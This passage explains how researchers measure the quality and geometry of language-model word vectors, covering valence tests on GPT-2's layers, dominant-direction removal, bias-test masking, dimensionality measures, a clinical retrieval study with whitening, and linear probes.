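*ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages* (Toney-Wails and Caliskan, 2020) uses the single-word score to test the vectors' quality. It computes d(w) for every word in a lexicon that people had rated for valence, or pleasantness, and then takes Pearson's correlation between the scores and the ratings. This correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

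The human ratings of valence, or how pleasant a word is, came from three lexicons. Francis Bellezza and colleagues had college students rate 399 words in 1986. A list called ANEW has 1,034 words, and Amy Beth Warriner and colleagues extended it to 13,915 in 2013. The three lists share 381 words, and the correlation between any two lists' average ratings of those words is at least 0.97. Valence is appealing partly because people agree about it. A model whose vectors put "murder" among the pleasant words is plainly wrong, whereas two careful raters can differ over how similar a muscle is to a bone.

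On seven sets of English word vectors, the correlation with Bellezza's ratings was between 0.82 and 0.88, higher than on any of six older tests. Toney-Wails and Caliskan count this in the new test's favour. But the scores may also be high because the test is easy, since Bellezza's list consists mostly of very pleasant and very unpleasant words. The test is also little help in choosing between sets of vectors, because all seven scored so closely, and training vectors on only half of a large collection of film and television subtitles lowered the score by just 0.01.

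The results were fairly stable across languages and periods. Scores ranged from 0.73 for Turkish to 0.87 for English. Vectors trained on English text from each decade between 1800 and 1990 scored between 0.75 and 0.82, even though the ratings were from 1986. Associations between gender and science varied much more across the seven languages than associations between flowers and pleasantness. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) found that English, Polish and French largely share a direction for valence, but share less for arousal (how calm or excited a word seems) and dominance (how much in control it seems).

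### How VAST adds context

ValNorm needs one vector per word, but a contextual model represents the same word differently depending on the sentence and the layer. Wolfe and Caliskan therefore controlled the sentence in which each word appeared and tested every layer. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a lexicon of rated words. They used the same three as ValNorm.
2. Put each word into a context of one of four kinds, which the table below illustrates with "murder".
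3. Run the model and save the word's vector from every layer.
4. Compute d(w) in each layer, using vectors for the pleasant and unpleasant words from the same layer.
5. Take the correlation between these scores and the human ratings. This gives one VAST score for each layer and kind of context.

| Context | Example |
|---|---|
| Random | A Reddit comment that contains "murder" |
| Bleached (almost no other meaning) | "This is murder" |
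| Aligned | "It is very unpleasant to think of murder" |
| Misaligned | "It is very pleasant to think of murder" |

The template depends on the word's rating. The five templates range from very unpleasant to very pleasant, and neutral words get the same one in the aligned and misaligned settings. In the misaligned setting, only the tested words appear in clashing contexts, while the pleasant and unpleasant reference words stay in matching ones.

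If a layer's vectors reflect only the word itself, the kind of context should make little difference to the score. If they also reflect the context, the score for misaligned contexts should fall, because the sentence shifts each word's vector towards the wrong end of the scale.

In the aligned setting, the template is chosen using the human rating, so it reveals much of that rating. A model could score well by representing "very unpleasant" and ignoring "murder". The bleached and misaligned scores are better evidence of how the model represents the word itself.

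### What the test found in GPT-2

In layer 8 of GPT-2's 12 layers, the random, bleached and misaligned scores were within 0.01 of one another on all three lexicons. Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that this layer best represents the word itself. The scores diverged in higher layers. At layer 11, the scores on Bellezza's words were 0.77 for aligned contexts, 0.76 for bleached, 0.72 for random and 0.55 for misaligned. How much context appears to matter therefore depends on which layer a researcher tests.

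Like GPT-2, XLNet predicts text and had a middle layer where the scores came closest together. But in RoBERTa, the relative of BERT that PLM-ICD uses to code medical notes, the scores diverged from the first layer onward. The layer 8 result therefore applies only to GPT-2 and doesn't show which layer to test in an encoder.

Wolfe and Caliskan also compared words that GPT-2 keeps whole with words it splits into several tokens. GPT-2 has a single token for 8,421 of Warriner's 13,915 words and splits the other 5,494. Wolfe and Caliskan randomly drew 5,494 of the single-token words and ran both sets in random contexts. Whole words scored 0.70 before the first layer, while split words scored at most 0.46, in layer 8.

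GPT-2's design probably explains the delay. Each piece of a split word starts with its own vector, and attention needs several layers to combine them. Because GPT-2's attention runs only backwards, the first piece's vector never includes information from the later pieces. This fits the finding that the last piece's vector gave better scores than the average of all the pieces' vectors.

The gap could matter in medical coding, since doctors' notes are full of long and uncommon terms. But Wolfe and Caliskan did not control for word frequency. Split words are rarer in the training text, and the model may represent them badly for that reason, whether or not it splits them. Wolfe and Caliskan also tested only general vocabulary, not medical terms.

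The strangest result was in the top layer, where the score fell to 0.32 in bleached contexts and was only 0.42 in aligned ones. Context can't explain these low scores, because a bleached context has almost no meaning of its own and an aligned one should help.

### Crowded vectors and dominant directions

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) averaged the cosines between the vectors of words taken at random from different sentences. If vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose steeply, until almost any two words in the last layer had a cosine close to 1. This crowding of vectors into a narrow cone is called anisotropy, and the paper also found it in BERT and in an older model, ELMo.

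Crowding makes raw cosines hard to interpret, because a high cosine doesn't necessarily mean that context barely changes a word. Suppose a word's vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95 with one another, while those of unrelated words in the same layer average 0.99. The word's own vectors are then further apart than those of unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average for random words from the measurement, which here gives −0.04.

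VAST is partly protected from crowding because d(w) depends on the differences between cosines, and their scale cancels out. A low score in a crowded layer must therefore mean that something other than pleasantness determines which cosines are larger. Wolfe and Caliskan attributed this to a few very large values in GPT-2's top layer, where 8 of a vector's 768 numbers account for more than 80% of its length.

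An invented example with three numbers per word shows how this can happen. The first number is large and the same for every word. The second depends on something unrelated to pleasantness, such as the kind of word likely to come next. The third records pleasantness.

| Word | Vector | After subtracting the average | After removing the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| joy | (100, 10, 3) | (0, 10, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |
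| grief | (100, 10, −3) | (0, 10, −3) | (0, 0, −3) |
| peace | (100, −10, 3) | (0, −10, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |
| murder | (100, −10, −3) | (0, −10, −3) | (0, 0, −3) |

At first every cosine is above 0.97, and "joy" is closer to "grief" (0.998) than to "peace" (0.980). Subtracting the average vector spreads the words out, but "joy" is still closer to "grief" (0.83) than to "peace" (−0.83). The words still vary most along the second number, so that is the dominant direction. After removing it, "joy" has a cosine of 1 with "peace" and −1 with "grief".

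Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, introduced this procedure for static vectors and found that it improved results on a range of word and sentence tasks. In symbols, if μ is the average vector and u₁ to u_k are the k dominant directions, then

new v = (v − μ) − [u₁·(v − μ)]u₁ − … − [u_k·(v − μ)]u_k

Principal component analysis, a standard method, finds the directions. The first is the direction along which the vectors vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. Each term in square brackets is how far the vector extends along one direction, and the formula subtracts that much of the direction from the vector.

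The researcher has to choose k, as *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) makes explicit. Mu and Viswanath's rule is about one direction for every hundred numbers in the vector, or about eight for GPT-2. Removing eight from the top layer had a large effect on the scores for Bellezza's words:

| Context | Layer 11 | Top layer | Top layer after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
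| Random | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Bleached | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Aligned | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Misaligned | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

The top layer still contained the information about the words, but cosine similarity did not capture it. For bleached and misaligned contexts, removal restores the score almost exactly to its value one layer earlier.

Other models and layers needed different values of k. XLNet's top layer improved from 0.56 to 0.76 with five directions removed, and most of the gain came from removing the first. In GPT-2's layer 8, removing two raised the bleached score to 0.87 and the aligned score to 0.90. Wolfe and Caliskan note that 0.90 beats ValNorm's best result of 0.88, but the aligned template supplies part of the answer, so the bleached score of 0.87 is the fairer comparison. The same layer 8 vectors also did slightly better than earlier GPT-2 vectors on the word-pair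 lists, scoring 0.50 against 0.45 on SimLex-999 and 0.66 against 0.64 on WordSim-353. This is evidence that the choice of k was not merely tuned to valence.

The dominant directions seem to serve different purposes in static vectors and in GPT-2. In static vectors, researchers suspect that they mostly record how common a word is, and *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) gives this as the reason for removing them. In GPT-2's top layer, they appear to help predict the next word. Wolfe and Caliskan trained a simple classifier to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using the vector of each sentence's last word. With only the top 11 directions, it got an F1 score of 0.65, the same as with the complete vector. In another experiment, a word's eight dominant directions predicted whether the next word was a noun slightly better than the rest of its vector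 did.

The directions are therefore not noise. Removing them changes only the researcher's copy of the vectors, and GPT-2 still has them when it runs. Whether they would do harm in a product depends on how the product uses the vectors. A classifier trained on top of the model can learn to give these eight directions little weight, but a program that only takes cosines, as some search systems do, cannot.

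### Why a low bias score can mislead

Dominant directions can hide a prejudice in the same way they can hide the unpleasantness of "murder". Wolfe and Caliskan ran ten standard association tests, also described in *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019), on GPT-2's top layer. The tests cover flowers and insects, instruments and weapons, race, gender, disease and age. After they removed eight dominant directions, eight of the ten tests showed stronger stereotyped associations.

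One way this can happen is through the standard deviation, which the effect size formula divides by. Suppose two groups of names differ by 0.03 in their average association with pleasant words, and the standard deviation across all the names is also 0.03. The effect size is 1.0, which is large by the usual convention. If dominant directions add unrelated variation and raise the standard deviation to 0.15, the effect size falls to 0.2, which counts as small, even though the gap between the groups has not changed. An auditor who saw only the 0.2 might approve the model.

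Grammatical gender can also hide an association. When Toney-Wails and Caliskan tested Polish word vectors for a link between men and science, they found the reverse of the usual stereotype. Most of the science words on the Polish list were grammatically feminine nouns. After they removed the direction for grammatical gender, the result moved back towards the stereotype.

A valence score from the same vectors is a useful check on a bias score. If a measurement can barely detect that people find murder unpleasant, its failure to detect a racial association is very weak evidence that the association is absent. This is roughly the case for GPT-2's untreated top layer, which has a bleached valence score of 0.32.

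However, a higher bias score after removing directions is not necessarily correct. Wolfe and Caliskan report that some effect sizes, especially for names, changed with the number of directions removed (k). Someone who wanted a high or low score could try several values of k and publish the most convenient result. A bias score is hard to interpret without the layer, the context and the value of k. Even with these details, the score describes vectors, and researchers dispute whether such association tests predict what a model does. Wolfe and Caliskan do suggest that masking may help explain why others had found bias in GPT-2's text.

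### What a good valence score leaves open

Wolfe and Caliskan acknowledge that sentence structure may distort the vectors in ways their test misses. They also note that the lexicons have one rating per word, so the test can't handle words with several senses. "Sentence" may be neutral in a grammar lesson and unpleasant in a courtroom, but it gets a single rating. This is a weakness in a test of contextual representations, and Word-in-Context was designed to measure how well models distinguish such senses.

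The VAST paper says less about how narrow a measure valence is. "Pneumonia" and "sepsis" are both unpleasant, so a model could confuse them completely and still score almost as well on VAST. The "to" in the query about a Brazilian traveller has no particular valence, so the test would not detect a model's failure to register its importance. Valence is more relevant to moderation, but a hateful post and a post that condemns hate may use equally unpleasant words. A high score therefore rules out only one kind of fault, though a low score is good evidence that something is wrong with the vectors or with how the researcher is reading them.

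Using ratings that people agree on gives the test clear correct answers, but it also leaves out words whose meaning people dispute, including reclaimed slurs, where moderation systems make many of their mistakes.

GPT-2 was also an old model by 2022. Wolfe and Caliskan chose it partly because the test requires access to a model's vectors, and GPT-2 was then the last model of its kind that OpenAI had made public. They also tested seven other models. The version of GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion weights had the best results, scoring 0.89 in bleached contexts and 0.93 in aligned ones. None of these models is close to what companies use in late 2026. Hodel and colleagues avoid the problem of dominant directions by using token probabilities instead of vectors, but their GPT-2 correlations with WordSim-353 also depended on the wording of the prompt. The correlation was 0.57 with one template and 0.74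 with another.

### Twenty-eight scales in newer models

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) tested many scales besides valence. It used a survey in which 1,750 Americans had rated words on scales such as kind–cruel, foolish–wise and soft–hard. Removing unsuitable scales and words that the models split into several tokens left 28 scales and 301 words. An average of 24 people had rated each word on each scale.

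The researchers computed a direction for each scale from ten pairs of opposites. For the good–bad scale, they subtracted the vector for "bad" from the vector for "good", did the same for pairs such as "great" and "awful", scaled each difference to length 1 and averaged them. A word's score is the cosine between its vector and that direction. In Google's Gemma 3 models (1 billion to 27 billion weights), these scores correlated with the human ratings at about 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

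The scales also overlap, as they do for people. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that people's ratings on dozens of scales mostly reduce to three: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. In the Gemma models, three combined scales accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation across all 28 scales, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. The first was clearly good–bad, and the third roughly matched activity. The second had more to do with vividness than strength, with "plain" at one end and "spicy" at the other. The fact that good–bad came first supports using valence for a quick test, but the three combined scales leave about half of the variation unexplained.

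These overlaps complicate the advice to remove dominant directions. Kozlowski and colleagues tried whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated. It reduced agreement with the human ratings by about 20% on average, so making vectors more even doesn't always improve them. They argue that "kind" and "soft" lie near each other because people connect the two ideas, so forcing them apart destroys meaning. This finding is compatible with the GPT-2 result, because removing eight directions from a badly distorted top layer is a much milder step than whitening, and Kozlowski and colleagues studied different vectors.

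They then moved a word's vector along one scale and asked the model about the word on another. After they pushed "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, the model also became more likely to call it kind. The side effect was larger when the two scales' directions were closer together. In the smallest model, moving a word along one scale shifted the probability of an answer on the most closely aligned scales by about 10 percentage points on average. This experiment gives better evidence than a correlation would that the model uses these directions, at least when it answers questions about single words.

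The study leaves one large gap in answering the 2022 complaint, because all its vectors come from the table of starting vectors, before any layer has mixed in context. They are static, like word2vec's, even though they belong to modern models. The study also left out split words, which had the lowest scores in GPT-2.

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1-8B on Reddit comments that people had labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral, and saved the last token's vector from the model's layers. For each emotion, they subtracted the average vector for neutral texts from the average for that emotion. They then asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, and used the emotion vectors to fit two directions that best reproduced those ratings.

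The fit was very close, with correlations of 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, but this is not surprising with only 27 points and several adjustable numbers. Sun and colleagues also ran a harder check on 44,728 English words that people had rated and that had not been used to find the directions. They measured how far each word's vector extended along the two directions. For valence, the correlation with the human ratings reached 0.71 in layer 6. That is well below GPT-2's 0.87, but the two figures shouldn't be compared directly, because Bellezza's 399 words are mostly extreme and the larger list contains many that are rare or nearly neutral.

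Similar pairs of directions appeared in two Qwen3 models. Sun and colleagues also cite a study by Anthropic's researchers, who independently found similarly arranged emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose vectors outsiders can't examine. Small models can also separate good from bad. In *Negative Before Positive* (2026), three small models' predictions leaned the right way for 79% to 95% of prompts containing good or bad news. A Llama model with about 1 billion weights had the lowest figure.

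For arousal, the correlation with human ratings never rose above 0.23 in any layer. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the task, which presents words without context, since how exciting a word is depends on the situation. If they are right, the low figure reflects the missing context more than a fault in the model. Either way, the same method applied to the same vectors gave 0.71 for valence, so a good valence score does not show how well a model represents other dimensions of meaning.

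## Measuring the geometry of representations without human ratings

People have rated thousands of words for pleasantness, but nobody has comparable ratings for web pages or discharge summaries. Some measures don't need ratings because they describe only how a model's vectors are spread out in space. An engineer with access to the vectors can compute these measures for any text in any language, but there is no correct amount of spread to compare the results with.

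### Counting the directions in use

Vectors with 768 numbers can vary in 768 independent directions, but most of the variation may lie along a few of them. Del Giudice (2020) defines effective dimensionality as the number of directions with equal variation that would be equivalent to the data's actual directions, which vary by different amounts.

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a formula for such a number for use in signal processing. Principal component analysis finds the directions and the variance along each one. If p₁ to p_n are the directions' shares of the total variance, then

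effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − … − p_n ln p_n)

The sum inside the brackets is the entropy of the shares, which is higher when they are more even. Suppose four directions have shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The first contributes 0.030 to the sum and the others 0.046 each, for a total of 0.168, so the effective rank is exp(0.168), or about 1.2. If all four shares are 0.25, the sum is 1.386 and the effective rank is 4. The vectors vary in four directions in both cases, but in the first case they lie almost along a line.

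Some researchers apply the formula to shares of variance, as here, and others apply it to shares of the singular values of the table of vectors, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Using singular values gives about 2.2 for the uneven example, so two published effective ranks are comparable only if the researchers used the same method.

The participation ratio is simpler:

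participation ratio = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_n²)

It is 1.06 for the uneven shares and 4 for the equal ones. Matrix entropy generalises both measures, with a setting α that controls how much the small shares count:

S = ln(p₁^α + p₂^α + … + p_n^α) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, S becomes the logarithm of the effective rank, and at α = 2 it is the logarithm of the participation ratio. Kuznetsov, Butakov and colleagues show in *Information-Theoretic Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* that several popular measures belong to this family. Agreement among three of them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated measures.

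Intrinsic dimension also allows for curved shapes. Points spread evenly around a circle vary equally in two directions, so their effective rank is 2, but the angle alone is enough to locate each point, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. One way to estimate intrinsic dimension is to count the pairs of points within a small distance of each other. Doubling that distance roughly doubles the count if the points lie along a line and quadruples it if they lie on a surface.

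For text, estimated intrinsic dimension depends partly on genre. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2026), Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues found values of about 8 for scientific prose and about 9 for encyclopedia articles. Once they controlled for length, intrinsic dimension did not correlate with measures of how well a model predicts the text.

### Why a higher number is not always better

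A low participation ratio can mean that the vectors have collapsed, so that different texts look alike, or that the model has discarded irrelevant detail. In the earlier example with "joy", "grief", "peace" and "murder", the ratio is 1.18 after subtracting the average vector. Removing the dominant direction lowers it to 1, the minimum, but also makes the cosines separate pleasant words from unpleasant ones.

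High matrix entropy may mean that the model records many different features of a text, but noise also raises it. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, replaced some tokens in Wikipedia passages with random ones. Matrix entropy rose, especially in the first few layers, although the passages made less sense. They also compared Llama 3 with two versions that other researchers had adapted to produce better embeddings. Entropy within a passage was higher than in the original model for one version and lower for the other.

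The number of texts also matters. Once their average is subtracted, 100 vectors can vary in at most 99 directions, even if each contains 4,096 numbers. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that small samples strongly bias the participation ratio and offers a corrected version, tried on a language model among other data. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes how noise in the vectors makes the participation ratio too high, while a small sample makes it too low, especially when the true value is high. A participation ratio published without its sample size is therefore hard to interpret.

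### Which layer has the most useful vectors

Skean and colleagues used these measures to study how representations change from layer to layer. They tested the generative models Pythia and Llama 3, as well as BERT and Mamba, which doesn't use attention. They scored vectors from every layer on 32 tasks, including grouping articles by subject, detecting toxic comments and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average advantage was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through. Part of the advantage may come from choosing the best of many layers after seeing the scores.

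A likely reason is that the final layer of a generative model specialises in predicting the next token. This fits the result for GPT-2, whose top layer had much lower valence scores than the layer below it.

The researchers then compared the measures with task scores across the layers of one small model, Pythia-410M, and found a strong relationship for all of them. The strongest included curvature, which is how sharply the path from one token's vector to the next turns, and two measures of whether misspelled copies of the same text get similar vectors. But the main statistic, distance correlation, runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't show whether a measure rises or falls with the scores. Rank correlations in the appendix show that all but one of the measures tended to fall as performance rose. Layers with lower entropy tended to do better in this model, so picking the layer with the highest entropy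 would probably have been a bad choice.

In BERT, different measures were most strongly related to the scores. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they appear, because Pythia-410M has only 24 layers and each one modifies the output of the layer before it. Any two quantities that change gradually with depth can correlate strongly across so few related points.

Later studies also found that the final layer is often not the best, but their best layers were closer to the end of the model. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that scores on most types of task rose from the early to the middle layers, dipped, and then recovered, usually peaking in the last few layers. *ReverseEOL* (2026) tested sentence similarity in three models with about 7 billion weights each and found that the next-to-last layer was the best or close to it. None of the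 32 tasks in the study by Skean and colleagues involved finding a document in a collection, the task where choosing a middle layer can hurt results the most.

### Layers and crowding in clinical search

Mikkelsen (2026), in *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction*, tested 11 models on medical documents, two of them in a second configuration, for a total of 13 configurations. The models ranged from BERT and its medical variants, BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, to versions of Mistral with 7 billion weights. Some were general-purpose language models, and others had extra training for retrieval, which teaches a model to place a query near the right document.

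The test used three collections of 100 documents each: medical transcriptions, published case reports and notes written by a language model. For each collection, GPT-4o wrote 100 keyword queries and 100 queries in ordinary language, using information about the documents. Each query had one correct document. Models were scored by mean reciprocal rank over the top ten results, so a model that always ranked the correct document first would score 1.

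The table shows the average scores for eight configurations. The last column gives the final layer's score after whitening, which makes the vectors vary equally in every direction.

| Model | Best early layer | Lowest middle layer | Final layer | Final layer, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base (retrieval) | 0.400 | 0.106 | 0.872 | 0.826 |
| BioLORD (medical, retrieval) | 0.602 | 0.414 | 0.798 | 0.777 |
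| BERT-base | 0.240 | 0.094 | 0.250 | 0.449 |
| BioBERT (medical) | 0.350 | 0.170 | 0.398 | 0.592 |
| BioMistral (medical) | 0.440 | 0.035 | 0.424 | 0.585 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.551 | 0.031 | 0.522 | 0.683 |
| E5-Mistral (retrieval), standard settings | 0.379 | 0.044 | 0.318 | 0.622 |
| E5-Mistral (retrieval), altered settings | 0.430 | 0.036 | 0.663 | 0.729 |

Every model did worst in its middle layers. The low point was usually between layers 4 and 7 in 12-layer encoders, and in layer 11 or 12 of the 32-layer models. These positions are approximate because Mikkelsen looked for the low point only around the middle of each model. The article describes the large generative models as improving steadily with depth, but its figures for Phi-3-mini fall from 0.551 to 0.031 before recovering.

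The models differed mainly in how far the participation ratio recovered from its lowest point. In BGE-base, it was 2.57 times as high in the final layer as at that point, compared with 1.15 times in BERT-base, which has the same architecture but no retrieval training. This makes sense because retrieval training scores the final layer's output and so affects that layer most directly. Following the general advice to use a middle layer could cut BGE-base's score from 0.872 to about 0.1. Testing at an intermediate layer would also be a poor way to choose between the models. Among eight of the smaller configurations, the ranking at layer 9 was closer to the reverse of the final ranking than to the final ranking itself.

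Medical training helped much less than retrieval training. BioBERT, trained on biomedical text, scored 0.398, well below BGE-base, a retrieval model with no medical specialisation. A hospital could therefore choose a poor search model if it relied on the word "clinical" in the name.

Crowding, or anisotropy, explains some but not all of these differences. The average cosine between two documents was above 0.92 for BERT-base, BioBERT, ClinicalBERT and Phi-3-mini, and 0.30 for BioLORD. But E5-Mistral's standard configuration had the second-lowest average, 0.55, and one of the worst retrieval scores. Across the layers of a single model, retrieval scores usually correlated more strongly with the participation ratio (median correlation 0.94) than with the average cosine.

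### What whitening repaired

To whiten a vector, the program takes each direction uᵢ in turn, measures how far the vector extends from the average μ, and divides by the documents' typical spread in that direction:

new extent = [uᵢ·(v − μ)] / √(λᵢ + ε)

Here λᵢ is the variance along uᵢ, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Mikkelsen then rescaled each vector to length 1. If the variances are 97, 1, 1 and 1, whitening divides the vectors by about 9.8 in the first direction and by 1 in the others. This raises the effective rank from 1.2 to 4 without adding any information. A higher effective rank after whitening is therefore not evidence that it helped.

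Mikkelsen computed the whitening correction from 80 documents and tested it by ranking all 100 for queries whose answers were among the other 20. Seven configurations improved by 0.066 to 0.304. The other six, all encoders trained for retrieval, got worse by 0.021 to 0.051. The unequal variances of their directions were probably useful, and whitening undid some of what training had achieved.

Even after whitening, none of the seven models reached the uncorrected scores of the other six. BM25, a keyword search method that uses no vectors, did better still. It scored 0.87, 0.92 and 0.96 on the three collections, while the best embedding model averaged about 0.88. Mikkelsen had run BM25 to check that the queries matched their documents, and its rankings had only a low to moderate correlation with those of the embedding models, so the vectors were not simply reproducing keyword search. Still,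 on this test a hospital would have done better with BM25 than with any of the whitened models. Whitening also worked less well on the synthetic notes, and it can't fix a poor method of splitting up documents.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because 80 documents vary in at most 79 directions, while the vectors have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. In the remaining directions, λᵢ is zero and the result depends entirely on ε. At the study's setting of 0.00001, the formula multiplies anything in those directions by 316. Changing ε moved some models' scores by up to 0.75 and turned gains into losses for several. But the six retrieval encoders did worse at every setting of ε. Mikkelsen expects the problem to disappear with the tens of thousands of documents in a real hospital's records, but has not tested this.

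Mikkelsen also acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval training, because the models also differ in how they split words, their training text, their size and how they combine token vectors into one. Such differences can have a large effect. E5-Mistral's score rose from 0.318 to 0.663 when Mikkelsen averaged all the token vectors instead of using the last one and also dropped the instruction before each query. Because he made both changes together, it's unclear which one helped. A score as low as 0.318 from a model built for retrieval may also mean that something in the test didn't suit it.

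E5-Mistral also complicates Mikkelsen's main conclusion that whitening helps models without retrieval training, because E5-Mistral had such training and gained the most. To accommodate this result, the article groups models by how they responded to whitening, which makes the pattern partly true by definition.

The models' rankings stayed fairly stable on larger collections of 400 and 500 documents, though all five models scored lower in the second round of these checks. These collections are still far smaller than a hospital's archive, where a query may have several right answers and many notes are near-copies. Clinicians would also word their queries differently from GPT-4o. Mikkelsen offers the results as a guide to further testing, not a standard for deployment.

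### Text quality and the effect of length

Other researchers have used geometry to judge text instead of models. Yusupov, Maksimov and colleagues proposed in *From Internal Representations to Text Quality* (September 2025) that a model's vectors could be used to measure the quality of a text without human ratings. They had eight generative models rewrite 1,000 English film reviews and six "tester" models read the results. They then computed effective rank, intrinsic dimension and several other measures from the testers' vectors.

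All six testers ranked the generators in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.947 between any two testers. Text with higher effective rank also tended to be more predictable to GPT-2, which the researchers treated as a sign of fluency. But the agreement shows only that the testers respond to the same property of the text, which may not be quality. Qwen 2.5 came last in the combined geometric ranking, although its rewrites shared the most wording with the originals.

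Text length is an obvious alternative explanation. The researchers computed the measures from one vector per token, so a text of 50 tokens can't have an effective rank above 50, while longer texts can. When the generators wrote scientific abstracts from titles, their average lengths ranged from 159 to 279 words. If effective rank rose by 1 for every ten words, a hypothetical rate, the generator with the longest average would score 12 points higher than the one with the shortest, even if it wrote no better.

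In a June 2026 revision, Yusupov and colleagues retested their own proposal. They estimated how much of each geometric measure a linear relationship with text length could explain, then analysed what was left. They found no consistent link between the measures and text quality, which reverses the main claim of the first version. A link could still exist for other kinds of quality or text, because the linear adjustment may not remove the whole effect of length and most of the new tests used English scientific abstracts.

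The measures were more useful for telling sources apart. With six possible sources, accuracy was 69% to 78%, depending on the set-up, compared with about 17% for guessing. The researchers think the measures capture something besides length, but they don't know what. A model can have a recognisable style without writing well, so this result is compatible with the lack of a link to quality.

The revision also weakened the case for using a small tester, which the first version had recommended, because consistent rankings required testers with at least 7 or 8 billion weights. On human writing, between 88% and 97% of the variation in the measures came from the choice of tester rather than from differences between paragraphs, so a pass mark set with one model would mean little for another.

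### Using geometry as a check before deployment

These measures are best suited to finding large faults by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself on the same texts and at the same layer. Yusupov and colleagues tried this with compressed models, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. An estimate of intrinsic dimension detected the severe damage from 2-bit storage but could not clearly separate 4-bit storage from the original. A company could easily run such a check after every update, since it needs no labels. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that simple faults of the kind effective rank detects explain most cases where models trained without labels fail to generalise.

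A fixed cutoff would be much less reliable. In the clinical study, a rule that rejected models with an average cosine above 0.9 would have excluded Phi-3-mini (0.97) and accepted E5-Mistral's standard configuration (0.55), although Phi-3-mini was better at finding the right document. An unusual value is a reason to run a task test, which is still needed when the value is normal.

Some serious faults do not affect these measures. Roy and Vetterli note that exchanging two rows of a table leaves its effective rank unchanged, and the same is true of participation ratio, matrix entropy across documents, average cosine and intrinsic dimension. All of these measures depend on which vectors are present, not on which text each vector belongs to. If a coding system swapped its vectors for "heart failure" and "no evidence of heart failure", it could give one patient a false diagnosis and miss another's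 real one, but none of these measures would change.

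## Reading task information from a model's internal activity

Unlike geometric measures, probes take into account which text each vector came from. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one chosen property of a text from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes in its layers as it processes the text. Researchers train probes on labelled examples, so they can test for a property that a task depends on, such as whether a note rules out a diagnosis.

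### How a linear probe works

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its coding model's vectors distinguish confirmed diagnoses from ruled-out ones. An engineer would take four steps.

1. Run the model on several thousand sentences that mention a diagnosis, and save one vector per sentence from a chosen layer. This could be the last token's vector or the average of all the tokens' vectors.
2. Label each sentence 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not.
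3. Fit a classifier to most of the labelled vectors, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.
4. Test the classifier on the remaining sentences.

A linear probe with two possible labels turns each vector into a score in the same way as the last step of CAML, the medical coding model:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the sentence's vector, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned number, and p is the predicted probability that the label is 1. Suppose each vector has only two numbers and training has produced w = (1.5, −2) and b = 0. A sentence about a confirmed diagnosis, with the vector (2, 1), gives w·h = 1 and p = 0.73. A sentence about a ruled-out diagnosis, with the vector (1, 2), gives w·h = −2.5 and p = 0.08. A simpler method sets w to the average vector of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones.

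The labels often come from existing datasets. For a toxicity probe, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used 561,808 online comments that people had marked as toxic or not, and averaged each comment's token vectors from the last layer. Linear probes often work well. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found that texts on six scientific topics were linearly separable in 11 generative models, and that the separation was clearer in deeper layers.

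Researchers usually evaluate probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off.

### What a high score can hide

A probe can score well for reasons unrelated to how the model works. If ruled-out diagnoses appeared mostly in short sentences, the hospital's probe could learn to recognise short sentences instead. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also warn that a layer can contain information that no later layer uses. And if the probe is complex enough, it may work out the answer itself rather than read it from the model's activity.

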